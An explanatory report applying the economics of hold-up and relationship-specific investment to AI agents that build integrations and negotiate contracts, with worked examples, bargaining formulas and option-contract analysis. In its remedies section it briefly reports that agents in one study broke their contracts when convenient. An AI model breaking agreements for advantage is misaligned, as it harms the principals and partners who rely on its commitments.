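# Hold-up problems when AI agents make relationship-specific investments for each other

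## What hold-up is and where AI agents meet it

In economics, hold-up occurs when one party uses a partner's sunk investment to obtain better terms from that partner. It can arise when a supplier retools a machine for one customer, or when a software firm writes a program that works only with one client's systems. By the time the two sides agree on a price, the supplier has already spent the money and has nowhere else to sell the result, so the customer can offer much less than the work cost. Economists call such spending a relationship-specific investment because it is worth more with one partner than with anyone else. The greater harm often comes earlier, when a supplier that expects hold-up invests less than would maximise the two parties' joint gain, or does not invest at all. This shortfall is called underinvestment.

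AI agents now do a lot of work that fits this description. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies use agents to connect their software to other companies' systems, and agents may soon negotiate the terms of that work too. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes hold-up as a risk wherever one agent must accept a loss early for a larger benefit later.

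### A worked example

Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* A seller has one unit to sell to one buyer. The unit is worth 10 to the buyer as it stands (all amounts are in thousands of dollars). The seller can adapt it to the buyer's needs at a cost of 8, which raises its value to the buyer to 22. Nobody else has any use for the unit in either form. Adapting it therefore adds 12 in value at a cost of 8, for a joint gain of 4.

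There is no contract. The seller decides whether to adapt, the buyer sees what the seller did and names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses. Economists solve a game like this by backward induction, working from the last move to the first and assuming that each party does what is best for itself at every step. Suppose the seller has adapted the unit and the buyer offers 1. If the seller accepts, it ends with 1 − 8 = −7. If it refuses, it ends with −8, because it has already spent the 8. The seller therefore accepts, and a buyer that knows this has no reason to offer more. The seller would also accept 1 for an unadapted unit, since it gets nothing if it refuses.

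| | Seller does not adapt | Seller adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the unit to the buyer | 10 | 22 |
| Price the buyer offers | 1 | 1 |
| Seller's profit | 1 | −7 |
| Buyer's profit | 9 | 21 |
| Joint profit | 10 | 14 |

A seller that works this out in advance compares 1 with −7 and leaves the unit as it is, so the joint gain of 4 is never realized.

The buyer loses too. If it could bind itself to pay 11 for an adapted unit, the seller would make 3 and the buyer 11, and both would be better off than they are without the adaptation. Any other price between 9 and 13 would also leave both better off. But the seller has little reason to trust a mere promise to pay 11, because once the seller has spent the 8, the buyer earns 10 more by offering 1 instead.

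This is a harsh case because the buyer has the right to make a single final offer. A seller with some influence over the price would recover part of its cost, and the size of that part determines how much it still invests.

### The conditions for hold-up

Hold-up depends on four features of the example, and a real deal may have them to a greater or lesser degree.

Adapting is risky only because the cost is sunk. If the seller could undo the adaptation and get its 8 back, it would refuse an offer of 1.

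The investment has little value elsewhere. If a second buyer would pay 15 for the adapted unit and nothing for the plain one, the first buyer would have to match that price, and the seller would make a profit of 7.

The parties settle the terms after the investment, which raises the question of why they do not agree on a price beforehand.

The answer is the remaining condition, that no court can verify the investment. Something is verifiable if a party can prove it to a court or other enforcer; it isn't enough that both parties can see it. In the example, the buyer can see whether the seller adapted the unit, but a court cannot, so it cannot enforce a promise to pay 11 only for an adapted unit. A court can enforce a promise to pay 11 whatever the seller does, but then the seller collects the 11 without adapting the unit and saves the 8.

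In practice, verification is more a matter of degree. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, note that a party can gain from breaking even a perfectly enforceable contract if waiting for a court would cost the other side too much. In their example, the owner of a printing press threatens to remove it from a newspaper's plant. The threat is illegal and a court might forbid it, but even a short stoppage would cost the publisher a lot of money. A firm has similar leverage if it can cut off a partner's access to its systems long before a court hears the dispute.

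### Where the theory came from

The theory grew out of the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why a firm makes some things itself and buys others. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) traces his own answer to a 1971 paper that distinguished generic assets from specific ones. Generic assets have other uses, and ordinary market contracts usually work well for them. Specific assets make buyer and supplier depend on each other, and the advantage of bringing both under one owner grows with that dependence.

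Klein and colleagues give the example of a publisher who rents a press for $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and its purchase price works out at $4,000 a day. The only other publisher who could use the press where it stands would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can therefore push the rent down to just above $3,500 and still keep the press, which costs the owner nearly $2,000 a day. The publisher might claim that business is bad to justify the lower rent. The owner, in turn, can invent breakdowns to extract a higher rent from a publisher with no other press at hand. Klein and colleagues expected both sides to waste money guarding against this, for instance on standby facilities, and to choose less specialised equipment to avoid being locked in. They credited the term "hold up" to Victor Goldberg, who had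 used it in a 1976 study of government regulation.

Williamson (1985) added in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* that dependence keeps growing after the deal begins. Staff learn the job and the two firms develop a shared shorthand, but the resulting savings last only as long as the relationship does. A buyer that could once choose among many suppliers now deals with one that is costly to replace, a change he called the "fundamental transformation". Both sides then have a reason to haggle over the gain from any improvement, and some improvements are never proposed because the haggling would use up the gain.

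Two later papers turned these arguments into formal theory. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, objected that earlier writers had not explained why a self-interested supplier would behave any better as a self-interested employee. In their model, two managers make investments that a contract cannot cover, because the investments are too complex to describe or consist of effort that no outsider can verify. The contract can only assign ownership, which they define as residual control, the right to decide how an asset is used wherever the contract does not specify it. Ownership then affects who gains from later bargaining, and so who is willing to invest. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, asked whether the parties could fill the gaps in a contract by agreeing in advance on a procedure for revising it. They found that such a procedure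 is severely limited because the parties can always agree to replace the old contract with a new one.

### What agents build for one partner

Much of the work that AI agents do between firms is integration, which means making one organisation's software exchange data with another's. An agent may write a connector, which is code that links its own firm's system to a partner's. It may also build a tool that both firms use, or a data pipeline that collects the partner's records, converts them to another format and delivers them on a schedule. Vendors now sell assistants for these jobs. *SnapGPT and the Rise of Integration Agents* (Garcia, 2026) describes one from the integration company SnapLogic that generates workflows from a user's description of what they want.

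The same kind of work can be generic or specific to one partner. A connector to a widely used public interface will work with hundreds of partners, while one that depends on a single partner's internal field names and approval steps will work only with that partner. Knowledge of the partner's systems is often the specific part. De Jagere and Sampath (2026) note in *IBM Integration Intelligence Hub gives AI the context to act* that a coding assistant may know how to create an interface or configure a data flow without knowing which integrations an organisation already has or which are current. An agent that learns this about one partner can use little of it with the next.

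Tuned prompts and workflows raise the same issue less visibly. A firm may spend weeks adjusting an agent's instructions until the agent handles one partner's orders, exceptions and vocabulary without errors. This is the software equivalent of the shared shorthand that Williamson described. A court can establish whether a connector runs, but it is much harder to prove whether an agent's instructions fit a partner's habits as well as they could.

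Agents also make such work cheaper, which reduces exposure to hold-up. A connector that took an agent an afternoon to build puts less money at risk than one that took a team a month, and it is easier to abandon.

### Who acts and who bears the loss

An agent acts for a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf it works. In their experiments, Yao and colleagues told each agent who its principal was and instructed it to maximise that principal's profit. The seller in the worked example likewise consists of an agent, which decides whether to adapt the unit, and a firm, which pays the 8. If the buyer then offers 1, the firm loses 7 and the agent loses nothing, since it has no money of its own.

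*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) found that agents still lacked the systems of identity and registration that let courts hold people and companies to account. It discusses registering every agent that enters into contracts to a person or organisation that is responsible for whatever the agent does. It also identifies difficulties with this solution, because the law seldom makes anyone liable for acts they could not have foreseen, and a principal is normally liable only for what its agent had actual or apparent authority to do. A seller that invests relying on a promise from the buyer's agent may therefore find that the promise does not bind the buyer. Another possibility is legal personhood, under which an agent could sue and be sued in its own name. The agent would then need assets of its own that a court could seize. Until some such system exists, the loss from hold-up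 falls on the principal that paid for the investment, so it is the principal that needs protection.

### What already happens and what is still expected

The security company runZero sells a platform that tracks the devices on a customer's network and their weaknesses. *Building custom integrations at AI speed with runZero* (Foit, 2026) describes a September 2026 release that lets customers use an AI of their choice to create and adapt custom integrations with the platform. A customer that does so pays for work that is probably of little use with a rival product. runZero has also announced that it will join another security company, Dragos, so customers who build for the platform now may have to negotiate their next renewal with a different owner. They are exposed to hold-up in the ordinary sense, although there is no sign that anyone has taken advantage of it.

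Agents of different firms can also exchange information directly. More than 150 organisations support Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to find and call each other. Cloud Wars, a trade publication, reported in 2025 that the meat producer Tyson Foods and the distributor Gordon Food Service were using it to share product data and sales leads. To prepare, Gordon had centralised its data on Google's cloud platform, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Gordon can use that platform to deal with any supplier, but anything the two companies built to make Tyson's data compatible with Gordon's is useful only between them.

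Relationship-specific investments already exist, but people still settle most of the terms. Meta's agent Muse, released in 2026, negotiates on behalf of individual users. Yao and colleagues still describe firms handing procurement and sales to profit-maximising agents as something that "may next" happen.

### The remedies

To protect itself, the builder can first estimate how much a partner could take and decide whether the work is worth starting. The parties can then write contract terms that protect the investment, such as an option contract, which allows the buyer to buy at a fixed price but doesn't require it. They can test those terms on the agents that will use them, since Yao and colleagues found that one kind of option that had encouraged people to invest had no effect between AI agents. They can also back the contract with deposits or other penalties, because agents in *Evaluating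 Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) broke their contracts when it was convenient.

Where a contract cannot cover everything, the parties can choose who will own the finished connector, pipeline or tool, since the owner decides what the contract leaves open. If they expect to keep working together, each risks losing future business by taking advantage of the other. A bad reputation can also lose it business with third parties, provided they learn what happened. The builder can reduce its dependence on the partner, for example by using common standards or finding a second customer for the work. The parties can also choose safeguards that suit the agents' dispositions, meaning their stable tendencies in dealing with others. An agent that maximises profit may need a safeguard that is unnecessary for one inclined to keep its promises.

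## Estimating how much is at stake

Before an agent builds anything for one partner, its principal can estimate how much the partner could take afterwards, and how much both sides would lose if the agent, expecting this, did less work. The first estimate starts from the quasi-rent, the difference between what a sunk investment earns with the intended partner and what it would earn in its next best use.

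The estimate of how much is at stake depends on what counts as the "next best use." In the printing-press example from Klein and colleagues, the press would earn only $1,000 a day if the owner moved it elsewhere, which is $3,000 less than it earns from its publisher after operating costs. Klein and colleagues called this difference the "quasi-rent." The publisher can take at most $2,000 of it, the "appropriable" part, because a second publisher would rent the press where it stands. A builder needs the smaller figure because it reflects the best alternative actually available.

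### The quasi-rent of a data pipeline

Suppose an agent builds a pipeline that collects a retailer's order records, converts them and delivers them every hour. The pipeline costs $30,000 to build and $45,000 to maintain over three years, and the retailer is to pay $85,000 in instalments. The deal is exclusive, so the agent may reuse the work for another customer only if the deal ends. Reusing some parts would then save it money on the next job.

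| Part of the pipeline | Cost to build | Saving on a job for another customer |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, logging and error alerts | 8 | 8 |
| Connector to a widely used database | 6 | 6 |
| Conversion of the retailer's field names and codes | 9 | 0 |
| Rules for the retailer's approvals and exceptions | 5 | 0 |
| Agent instructions tuned to the retailer's orders | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 14 |

The retailer pays 85, which is 40 more than the upkeep of 45. The pipeline's next best use is worth 14, so the quasi-rent is 26. Once the pipeline exists, the builder does better to continue at any price above 59, which covers the upkeep and the 14 it gives up by staying. The retailer could therefore push the price down to almost 59. The builder would have spent 75 in all, so it would lose almost 16.

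A builder can often sell the same software twice, unlike a printing press. Without the exclusivity clause, the builder could reuse the generic parts whether or not the retailer paid, so it would gain nothing by walking away. It would accept any price above 45, and the retailer could take up to 40. The builder's worst loss would still be 16, because it would earn the 14 elsewhere either way. Reusable code limits the loss, but it improves the builder's bargaining position only if the builder has to choose between customers.

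The savings in the last column also depend on finding another customer. Lewin-Solomons (2004), in *Market-induced Asset Specificity*, notes that suppliers often feel vulnerable to hold-up even when their investments are generic, and attributes this to the market they sell in. A cautious builder counts savings only on jobs it can expect to win, and these may be far fewer than the jobs its code would suit.

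The quasi-rent is the most a partner can take, and bargaining may leave the builder with some of it. Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, discusses Fisher Body, which invested in capacity to make car bodies for General Motors. General Motors could threaten to stop buying, which would put at risk the whole value of the capacity specific to it, and in principle could use that threat to obtain part of the value as a lump sum or through lower prices later. Theoretical models often assume that the partner takes half. For the pipeline, losing half of the quasi-rent of 26 would cut the price by 13 to 72 and turn the builder's expected profit of 10 into a loss of 3.

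### How a smaller share reduces investment

To see how far a smaller share of the return reduces the builder's spending, suppose that spending *i* on a pipeline creates a value of 8√*i*. The square root means that each further thousand dollars adds less value than the one before. The builder pays the whole cost and receives a share *s* of the value, so its profit is

8*s*√*i* − *i*.

This profit is greatest when one more dollar of spending brings the builder exactly one more dollar, which happens when 4*s*/√*i* = 1, so the builder spends *i* = 16*s*².

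If the builder received the full return (*s* = 1), it would spend 16 and create a value of 32, for a joint surplus of 16. With an equal split (*s* = ½), it spends 4 and creates a value of 16, for a surplus of 12. The parties still trade and the builder still makes a profit of 4, but a quarter of the possible surplus is lost. Spending falls by three quarters, much more than the surplus, because the builder leaves out the work that adds least. In general, under an equal split, each party invests only up to the point where half of the extra return covers the extra cost (Yang, 2021, *Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation*).

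When a job is all or nothing, a small change in the investor's share of the added value can decide whether the work happens. In the example of the seller who can adapt a unit for one buyer, adapting costs 8 and adds 12 in value, so the seller needs at least two thirds of the added value to cover its cost. Half would give it only 6, so it would not adapt the unit, and the parties would lose the gain of 4.

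### How much another customer helps

These figures assume that the work is worthless to anyone else. Suppose instead that a fraction *r* of its value would survive with another partner, and that the builder can serve only one of the two. A standard way to predict the outcome is Nash bargaining, in which each side gets its fallback plus half of what they gain by agreeing. The builder's fallback is *r* times the value and the partner's is zero, so the builder's share is

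*s* = *r* + (1 − *r*)/2 = (1 + *r*)/2.

If half of the value survives, the builder receives three quarters of it, spends 9 and creates a surplus of 15. The loss from hold-up falls from 4 to 1. In the example with the adapted unit, the seller would go ahead once a second buyer would pay 4 for the adaptation, a third of what it is worth to the first. A builder can raise *r*, for example, by keeping ownership of the code or using open standards.

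The partner may resist this because its profit falls from 8 to 6 when *r* rises from 0 to 0.5, while the builder's rises from 4 to 9. The builder gains enough to compensate the partner in advance and still be better off.

Under a rival view, the outside option principle, weak alternatives have no such effect. Suppose that the two sides take turns making offers and would normally settle on an equal split. The builder can go to another customer, but only by ending the talks for good. If that customer would pay less than the builder can get by staying, the partner can ignore the threat to leave. If the customer would pay more, the partner has to match that amount. The builder's share is therefore one half or *r*, whichever is larger.

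| Fraction of value that survives elsewhere (*r*) | Builder's share under Nash bargaining | Joint surplus | Builder's share under the outside option principle | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 13.75 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 15 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 15.75 | 0.75 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |

The better prediction depends partly on what the builder can do during a dispute. If it can run its pipeline for another customer while the talks continue, it keeps earning its fallback and can wait. If it can serve another customer only by leaving for good, a poor alternative gives it little leverage.

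The alternative must also reward the investment itself. *On the Relation between Asset Ownership and Specific Investments* (Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof, 2001) reports an experiment that varied what investors would receive if no trade took place. In theory, raising this payment leaves investment unchanged if it serves as a fallback during bargaining, and may reduce investment if the investor can get it only by quitting. An investor has no reason to invest more if the payment is the same however much it invests. The results supported these predictions about how investment would change, although average investment was higher than predicted. For a builder, then, an offer of unrelated work from a second customer does not raise *r*.

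Under the outside option principle, a good alternative for the partner can encourage the builder to invest. Suppose the buyer in the adaptation example could gain 12 from a different product. An equal split of the adapted unit's value of 22 would give the buyer only 11, so the seller must leave it 12. The seller keeps 10, or 2 after its cost of 8. If the seller does not adapt the unit, the unit is worth only 10, so the buyer goes elsewhere and the seller gets nothing. The seller therefore adapts. Without the buyer's alternative, an equal split would give the seller a profit of 5 on a plain unit and only 3 on an adapted one, so it would not adapt.

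Sloof, Sonnemans and Oosterbeek (2004), in *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle*, tested this implication. One player invested, and the pair then bargained over the proceeds with up to ten alternating offers. The non-investor held the outside option. Theory predicted efficient investment when the option was binding and hold-up when it was not. Investment fell short of the efficient level when the option was binding, and hold-up was milder than predicted when it was not. According to Yang's summary, the option's level had a small effect on investment.

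This result gives a builder little reason to trust the exact figures from either formula. In the example with *r* = 0.5, switching from one to the other lowers the expected surplus from 15 to 12 and the builder's profit from 9 to 4. A builder is safer planning on the lower figures and treating a weak second customer as a way to limit losses.

A builder also shouldn't expect much from keeping its alternatives secret. In *Price-setting power vs. private information*, Sloof (2008) studied a seller whose outside offer was equally likely to be 0 or 4,000. The unit was worth 4,000 to the buyer plus 100 for each unit of investment, and the efficient investment was 50. If the buyer names the price and knows the outside offer, it matches that offer, so the seller gains nothing by investing. A buyer that doesn't know the offer must choose between paying 4,000, which may be too much, and paying 0, which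 loses the deal half the time. An investment of 40 makes the deal valuable enough for the buyer to pay the higher price, so in theory the seller will invest 40. In an experiment with 160 students, however, Sloof found that secrecy had no effect on investment. Investors did invest more when they had the power to set the price, so a builder should pay close attention to who will set it.

### What partners take in practice

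Yang reviewed 26 experiments on hold-up published between 1993 and 2020. Investors underinvested to some extent in all of them, but by less than they would have if everyone cared only about their own payoff. Partners varied widely in how they divided the returns. In one experiment, more than half chose a division that left the investor with almost nothing. In another, by Ellingsen and Johannesson, almost half offered a division that gave both sides the same profit after subtracting the investor's cost.

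That second way of dividing the proceeds removes the problem in the square-root model. If the partner first refunds the cost *i* and then splits the rest equally, the builder's profit is half of the joint surplus. The builder therefore maximizes its profit by maximizing the surplus, so it spends 16 and each side earns 8. An equal split of the total value may look just as fair, but it leads the builder to spend only 4.

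A builder should therefore ask whether its partner can observe the cost of the work and is likely to take it into account. The participants in these experiments were students. An agent instructed to maximise its principal's profit has less reason than they did to refund anyone's costs, so the estimates based on self-interest are a more prudent starting point when the partner is such an agent.

### Whether cheaper coding removes the problem

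AI coding agents have made software much cheaper to build, which can make hold-up unimportant for a single job of fixed size. If the seller in the adaptation example gets half of the added value, it will adapt the unit once the cost falls below 6. But if the buyer can make one final offer of 1 whatever the seller has done, the seller will not adapt the unit even at a cost of 0.5.

Many integrations have no fixed size, because the builder can always cover more record types, handle more exceptions or test more cases. Let *i* now stand for the amount of work and θ for the cost of each unit of it. The builder's profit is 8*s*√*i* − θ*i*, so it chooses *i* = 16*s*²/θ². The joint surplus is 16/θ if the builder receives the full return and 12/θ if it receives half. When θ falls from 1 to ¼, these figures rise from 16 and 12 to 64 and 48. The loss is still a quarter of the possible surplus, but it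 grows from 4 to 16 because cheaper coding makes a larger project worthwhile and hold-up still keeps the builder from completing it.

The proportion stays exactly constant only because of the square root. If extra work stops adding value at some point, even a builder with a small share will reach that point once coding is cheap enough.

Construction is also often the smaller part of software's total cost. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, cites a common estimate that operating, maintaining, improving and retiring software takes 60–80% of its lifetime cost. The retailer's pipeline costs 30 to build and 45 to maintain, so a 90% cut in the building cost would lower the total only from 75 to 48. Agents may make maintenance cheaper too, although Klotz warns that AI-written code may need more checking and governance. Maintenance is less exposed to hold-up than construction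 because the builder pays for it gradually and can stop if the partner stops paying.

Klotz considers development with AI agents too new for large-scale empirical study. The earlier research that Klotz cites found language models most effective on well-specified, modular tasks and weaker at work that spans several systems. Newer agents may have narrowed that gap, but a general figure for savings on coding could still mislead someone estimating the cost of an integration. A firm can get a better estimate from its own past integrations by adding up model fees, staff time for review and the cost of later repairs.

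The best argument that cheap coding reduces hold-up is that it can raise *r*, the share of the pipeline's value that remains if the deal breaks down. *r* is higher if, for example, an agent can rewrite the retailer's field conversions for another retailer in a day. Under Nash bargaining, the proportion of the surplus lost to hold-up is (1 − *r*)²/4, whatever the cost of coding. It falls from a quarter when *r* is zero to a sixteenth when *r* is one half.

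But the partner can use the same tools. If the buyer's own agent could adapt a plain unit for 3, the buyer would never pay more than 3 extra for one the seller had adapted. A seller that had spent 8 would lose at least 5, and one that had spent 3 could at best break even. The buyer's agent should usually do the work in this case, because the buyer then keeps the full value of the improvement it pays for.

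<!-- Note for the editor: the Iyer and Schoar field experiment is left out. The researcher's note says the original lead was refused as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere, and the page supplied is a later version of the same study. If the study is cleared for use, it belongs under "What partners take in practice". -->

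## Writing contract terms that survive renegotiation

No court can verify the work in the adaptation example, so the parties need terms that depend on things a court can verify, such as whether a sale took place and at what price. In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) tested several such contracts on people. Yao and colleagues later tested them on AI agents, using the same numbers and a contract price of 15.

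### What each contract leads the seller to do

Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays 15 whether or not the seller adapts the unit, so the seller leaves it plain and saves the 8 that adapting would cost. The buyer foresees paying 15 for a unit worth 10 to it, a loss of 5, and refuses to sign. It might sign at a fixed price below 10, but the seller would still have no reason to adapt the unit.

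An option contract lets the buyer decide whether to buy after seeing the unit. Suppose the buyer must either buy at 15 or go without, and no later sale is possible at any other price. An adapted unit is worth 22, so the buyer gains 7 by buying it. A plain unit is worth only 10, so the buyer lets the option lapse. The seller earns 7 if it adapts the unit and nothing if it doesn't, so it adapts. The court never has to find out whether the seller adapted the unit, because the buyer's own interest leads it to pay only for an adapted one.

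That protection disappears if the parties can renegotiate the agreed terms after the investment. The buyer can then let the option lapse and make its own offer. Buying the adapted unit at 15 would leave the buyer with 7, while offering 1 leaves it with 21. The seller accepts, just as it would without a contract, so it has no reason to adapt the unit.

| Contract | Buyer's choice if the seller adapts | Buyer's choice if it does not | Seller's profit if it adapts | Seller's profit if it does not |
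|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Offers 1 | Offers 1 | −7 | 1 |
| Fixed price of 15 | Must buy at 15 | Must buy at 15 | 7 | 15 |
| Option at 15, no renegotiation | Buys at 15 | Does not buy | 7 | 0 |
| Renegotiable option at 15 | Lets it lapse, offers 1 | Lets it lapse, offers 1 | −7 | 1 |

### The prices at which an option works

Even without renegotiation, an option encourages adaptation only at some prices. At a price of 9, the buyer would also take a plain unit, so the seller would earn 9 by leaving it plain and 1 by adapting it. At 23, the buyer would never buy. The price must also cover the cost of adapting. Any price above 10 already covers the cost of 8, but if adapting cost 11, a price of 10.5 would be too low. The buyer would buy only an adapted unit, and the seller would lose 0.5 by supplying one.

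Yao and colleagues give the general condition. If *c* is the cost of adapting, *L* the value of the plain unit, *H* the value of the adapted one and *K* the option price, the seller adapts when

max(*L*, *c*) < *K* < *H*.

In the example, the price must lie between 10 and 22. Within that range, it determines only how the parties divide their joint profit of 14.

At a price of 15, each side earns 7. But a buyer that makes the final offer would earn 9 on a plain unit with no contract, so it would reject this option if it could deal without one. (In the experiments with AI agents, refusing to sign ended the deal.) The seller could persuade the buyer to sign by setting a price between 10 and 13, or by keeping the price at 15 and paying the buyer between 2 and 6 on signing.

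Prices close to either limit are risky when the parties are unsure of the values. At a price of 10.5, the buyer would take a plain unit that turned out to be worth 11 to it. At 21, it would reject an adapted unit that turned out to be worth 20, and the seller would lose its 8.

### When the seller makes the final offer

So far the buyer has made the final price offer. If the seller makes it instead, the seller can ask for nearly the full value of the unit. With no contract, the seller then earns about 22 − 8 = 14 by adapting and about 10 by not adapting, so it adapts.

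Now suppose the parties sign the renegotiable option at 15, hoping to protect the seller. If the seller adapts the unit and plans to ask 21, the buyer buys at 15 instead, and the seller earns 7. If the seller leaves the unit plain, the buyer lets the option lapse and the seller asks about 10. The seller now does better by not adapting, so joint profit falls from 14 to 10.

The option does harm because it caps the price of an adapted unit at 15 without reducing what the seller can get for a plain one. The seller would adapt again if the option price were above 18, since 18 − 8 = 10. A builder that expects to be in a strong position later, perhaps because nobody else can read the partner's old records, should be wary of giving the partner a right to buy at a moderate price.

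### Who benefits from the investment

Contracts work better when the investment benefits the party that makes it. Suppose a supplier delivers a data feed worth 22 to its buyer. Delivery costs the supplier 12, or 2 if it first spends 4 on automation. Without a contract, a buyer that makes the final offer will pay just over 2 once the automation is in place, and the supplier will lose nearly all of its 4. Under a fixed price of 15, the supplier earns 3 without the automation and 9 with it, so it invests. The buyer may ask for a lower price later, but the supplier can refuse and enforce the contract.

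Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, showed that an option can also protect investment if the seller holds it. The seller decides whether to deliver, and the payment depends on whether it does, so a court has to verify only delivery. Schmitz (2001), in *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts*, explained why renegotiation does not undermine this result. An investment that lowers the seller's costs raises what the seller would earn if talks failed and the original contract stood. The seller keeps that increase even if the buyer takes the whole gain from any new agreement.

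The amount of trade may also be uncertain. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, showed that a fixed-price contract for a suitable quantity can still lead one party to invest efficiently. Suppose a builder can automate a check and save $10 on every batch of records it delivers. The retailer will need either 100 or 300 batches, with equal probability, so the automation saves $2,000 on average. They sign a contract for 200 batches, then renegotiate once they know the right number and split the gain equally.

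If the retailer needs 300 batches, the builder has to share the savings on the extra 100. It keeps $2,500 of the $3,000 saved, and Edlin and Reichelstein call the other $500 a "holdup tax". If the retailer needs only 100, the builder can insist on delivering 200, so the retailer has to pay it to accept a smaller order. The automation then saves $1,000 but raises the builder's profit by $1,500, and the extra $500 is a "breach subsidy". The tax and the subsidy cancel on average, so the builder expects to receive the full $2,000 that the automation saves on average.

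This calculation assumes that a court will order the parties to do what they promised, a remedy called specific performance. The court needs to observe only delivery and payment. Under the more common remedy, expectation damages, a party that breaks the contract pays the other party what that party would have earned, so the court must estimate the other party's costs or the value it placed on the goods. Edlin and Reichelstein found that either remedy can work when one party invests, but that expectation damages are poorly suited to deals in which both invest.

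The adaptation example is harder because the seller pays and the buyer benefits. *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (Che and Hausch, 1999) found that if the parties to such a deal cannot commit not to renegotiate, no contract does better than signing nothing and bargaining afterwards. Schmitz gives the intuition, which the fixed price of 15 illustrates. Adapting the unit raises what the buyer would get under the contract from −5 to 7, while the seller would receive 15 either way. The investment therefore strengthens only the buyer's position in renegotiation.

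Much of what agents build benefits both the partner and the builder. A connector, for example, may give the partner better data and save its builder time on support. Edlin and Hermalin (2000), in *Contract Renegotiation in Agency Problems*, studied investment in an asset that has some value to the investor but more to the partner. They found that option contracts lead to the best outcome when the investment strengthens the investor's bargaining position more than it exposes the investor to hold-up.

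### Keeping the option open during talks

In *Hold-Up and Durable Trading Opportunities*, Watson and Wignall (2010) found that a contract can protect even an investment that benefits only the partner, depending on which party takes the step that completes the trade.

In one of their examples, a public-relations firm designs a logo for a health-care provider, which pays if it puts the logo on its website. A court can check whether the logo is on the website, even though it cannot judge how many customers the logo will attract. The provider will use the logo only if it is worth the price, so the firm has a reason to design a good one. In another example, an advertising agency designs a poster and decides whether to mount it on its own billboard. Paying the agency to mount the poster gives it no reason to design a good one, because it can mount a bad poster just as easily. The agency can then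 profit from good work only through later bargaining, as it would without a contract.

This favours paying for an integration when the partner switches the connector on, which both firms can log, rather than when the builder delivers it.

The option must also remain open while the parties renegotiate. The renegotiable option failed because the buyer let it lapse before making its offer, which left the seller with nothing to fall back on. If the option is still open when the buyer offers 1 for an adapted unit, the seller can refuse. The buyer then gains 7 by buying at 15 and nothing by going without, so it buys.

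The table shows the seller's profit, assuming the parties divide any gain from a new agreement in fixed shares. When the option is open, an adapted unit sells at 15 and there is nothing to renegotiate. The buyer will not pay 15 for a plain unit, so the parties bargain over its value of 10.

| Seller's share of the gain from bargaining | No contract, adapts | No contract, does not adapt | Open option at 15, adapts | Open option at 15, does not adapt |
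|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Half | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| All | 14 | 10 | 7 | 10 |

With the open option, the seller adapts if its share of the surplus is below 70%, whereas without a contract it adapts only if its share is above two thirds. The option therefore protects a seller with little or moderate bargaining power, and only a seller that expects to get most of the surplus anyway should avoid it.

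Economists disagree about how reliable this protection is. Lyon and Rasmusen (2004), in *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored*, argued that buyer options are enough for efficient investment once a model sensibly treats the buyer's threats to act inefficiently. Wickelgren (2007), in *The Limitations of Buyer-Option Contracts in Solving the Holdup Problem*, replied that hold-up returns if the parties discount the future and bargaining can last long enough.

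Watson and Wignall's analysis helps explain the disagreement, because the same open option can lead to either outcome. Suppose the buyer expects to be able to buy the adapted unit for 11 next month. It would gain 11 by waiting and only 7 by buying now, so it waits unless the delay would reduce the gain from waiting by more than about a third. A seller that expects the buyer to wait has reason to accept 11 at once. That would leave the seller with 3 after its cost, less than the 5 it could get for a plain unit, so it does not adapt. If both sides instead expect the buyer to pay 15, the buyer has no reason to wait.

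The contract can rule out the bad outcome with a price that falls slowly to zero. The buyer will certainly take the unit when the price reaches zero, and at every earlier date the next price cut is too small to be worth waiting for. Watson and Wignall assume that a plain unit is worthless. If it is worth 10, as in the adaptation example, a falling price will eventually lead the buyer to take a plain unit too, so the parties would need to check that the seller still earns more by adapting.

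*Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* (Evans 2005) extended the idea to deals in which both sides invest and neither knows in advance which product they will want. One party later sets the terms, the other holds an option that never expires, and one of them may have to post a deposit. The contract works only if each party's later bargaining depends on whether the other kept to their understanding, so it would not protect investment between agents that ignore past behavior when they bargain.

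### Commitments not to renegotiate

If the parties could make their terms final, they would need none of this. The option at 15 would work as written. A contract that let the seller name a single price after the investment, which the buyer could only accept or refuse, would also work, because the seller would adapt the unit and ask for almost 22.

The law makes such a commitment difficult. In *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018), the UK Supreme Court quoted the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1919 that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." The court still enforced a clause that required any change to be in writing, but such a clause does not stop two parties from signing a written change. If the option lapses on an adapted unit, both have a reason to sign one, because both would gain from a sale at any price between 0 and 22.

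Schmitz notes that economists who doubt such commitments often rely on a similar one themselves. Their models may let one party make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which assumes that this party will walk away from a profitable deal if the other refuses. A seller offered 1 might reasonably refuse and wait for a better offer. If the buyer can walk away at that point, it is not obvious why it couldn't also keep a promise never to reopen the contract.

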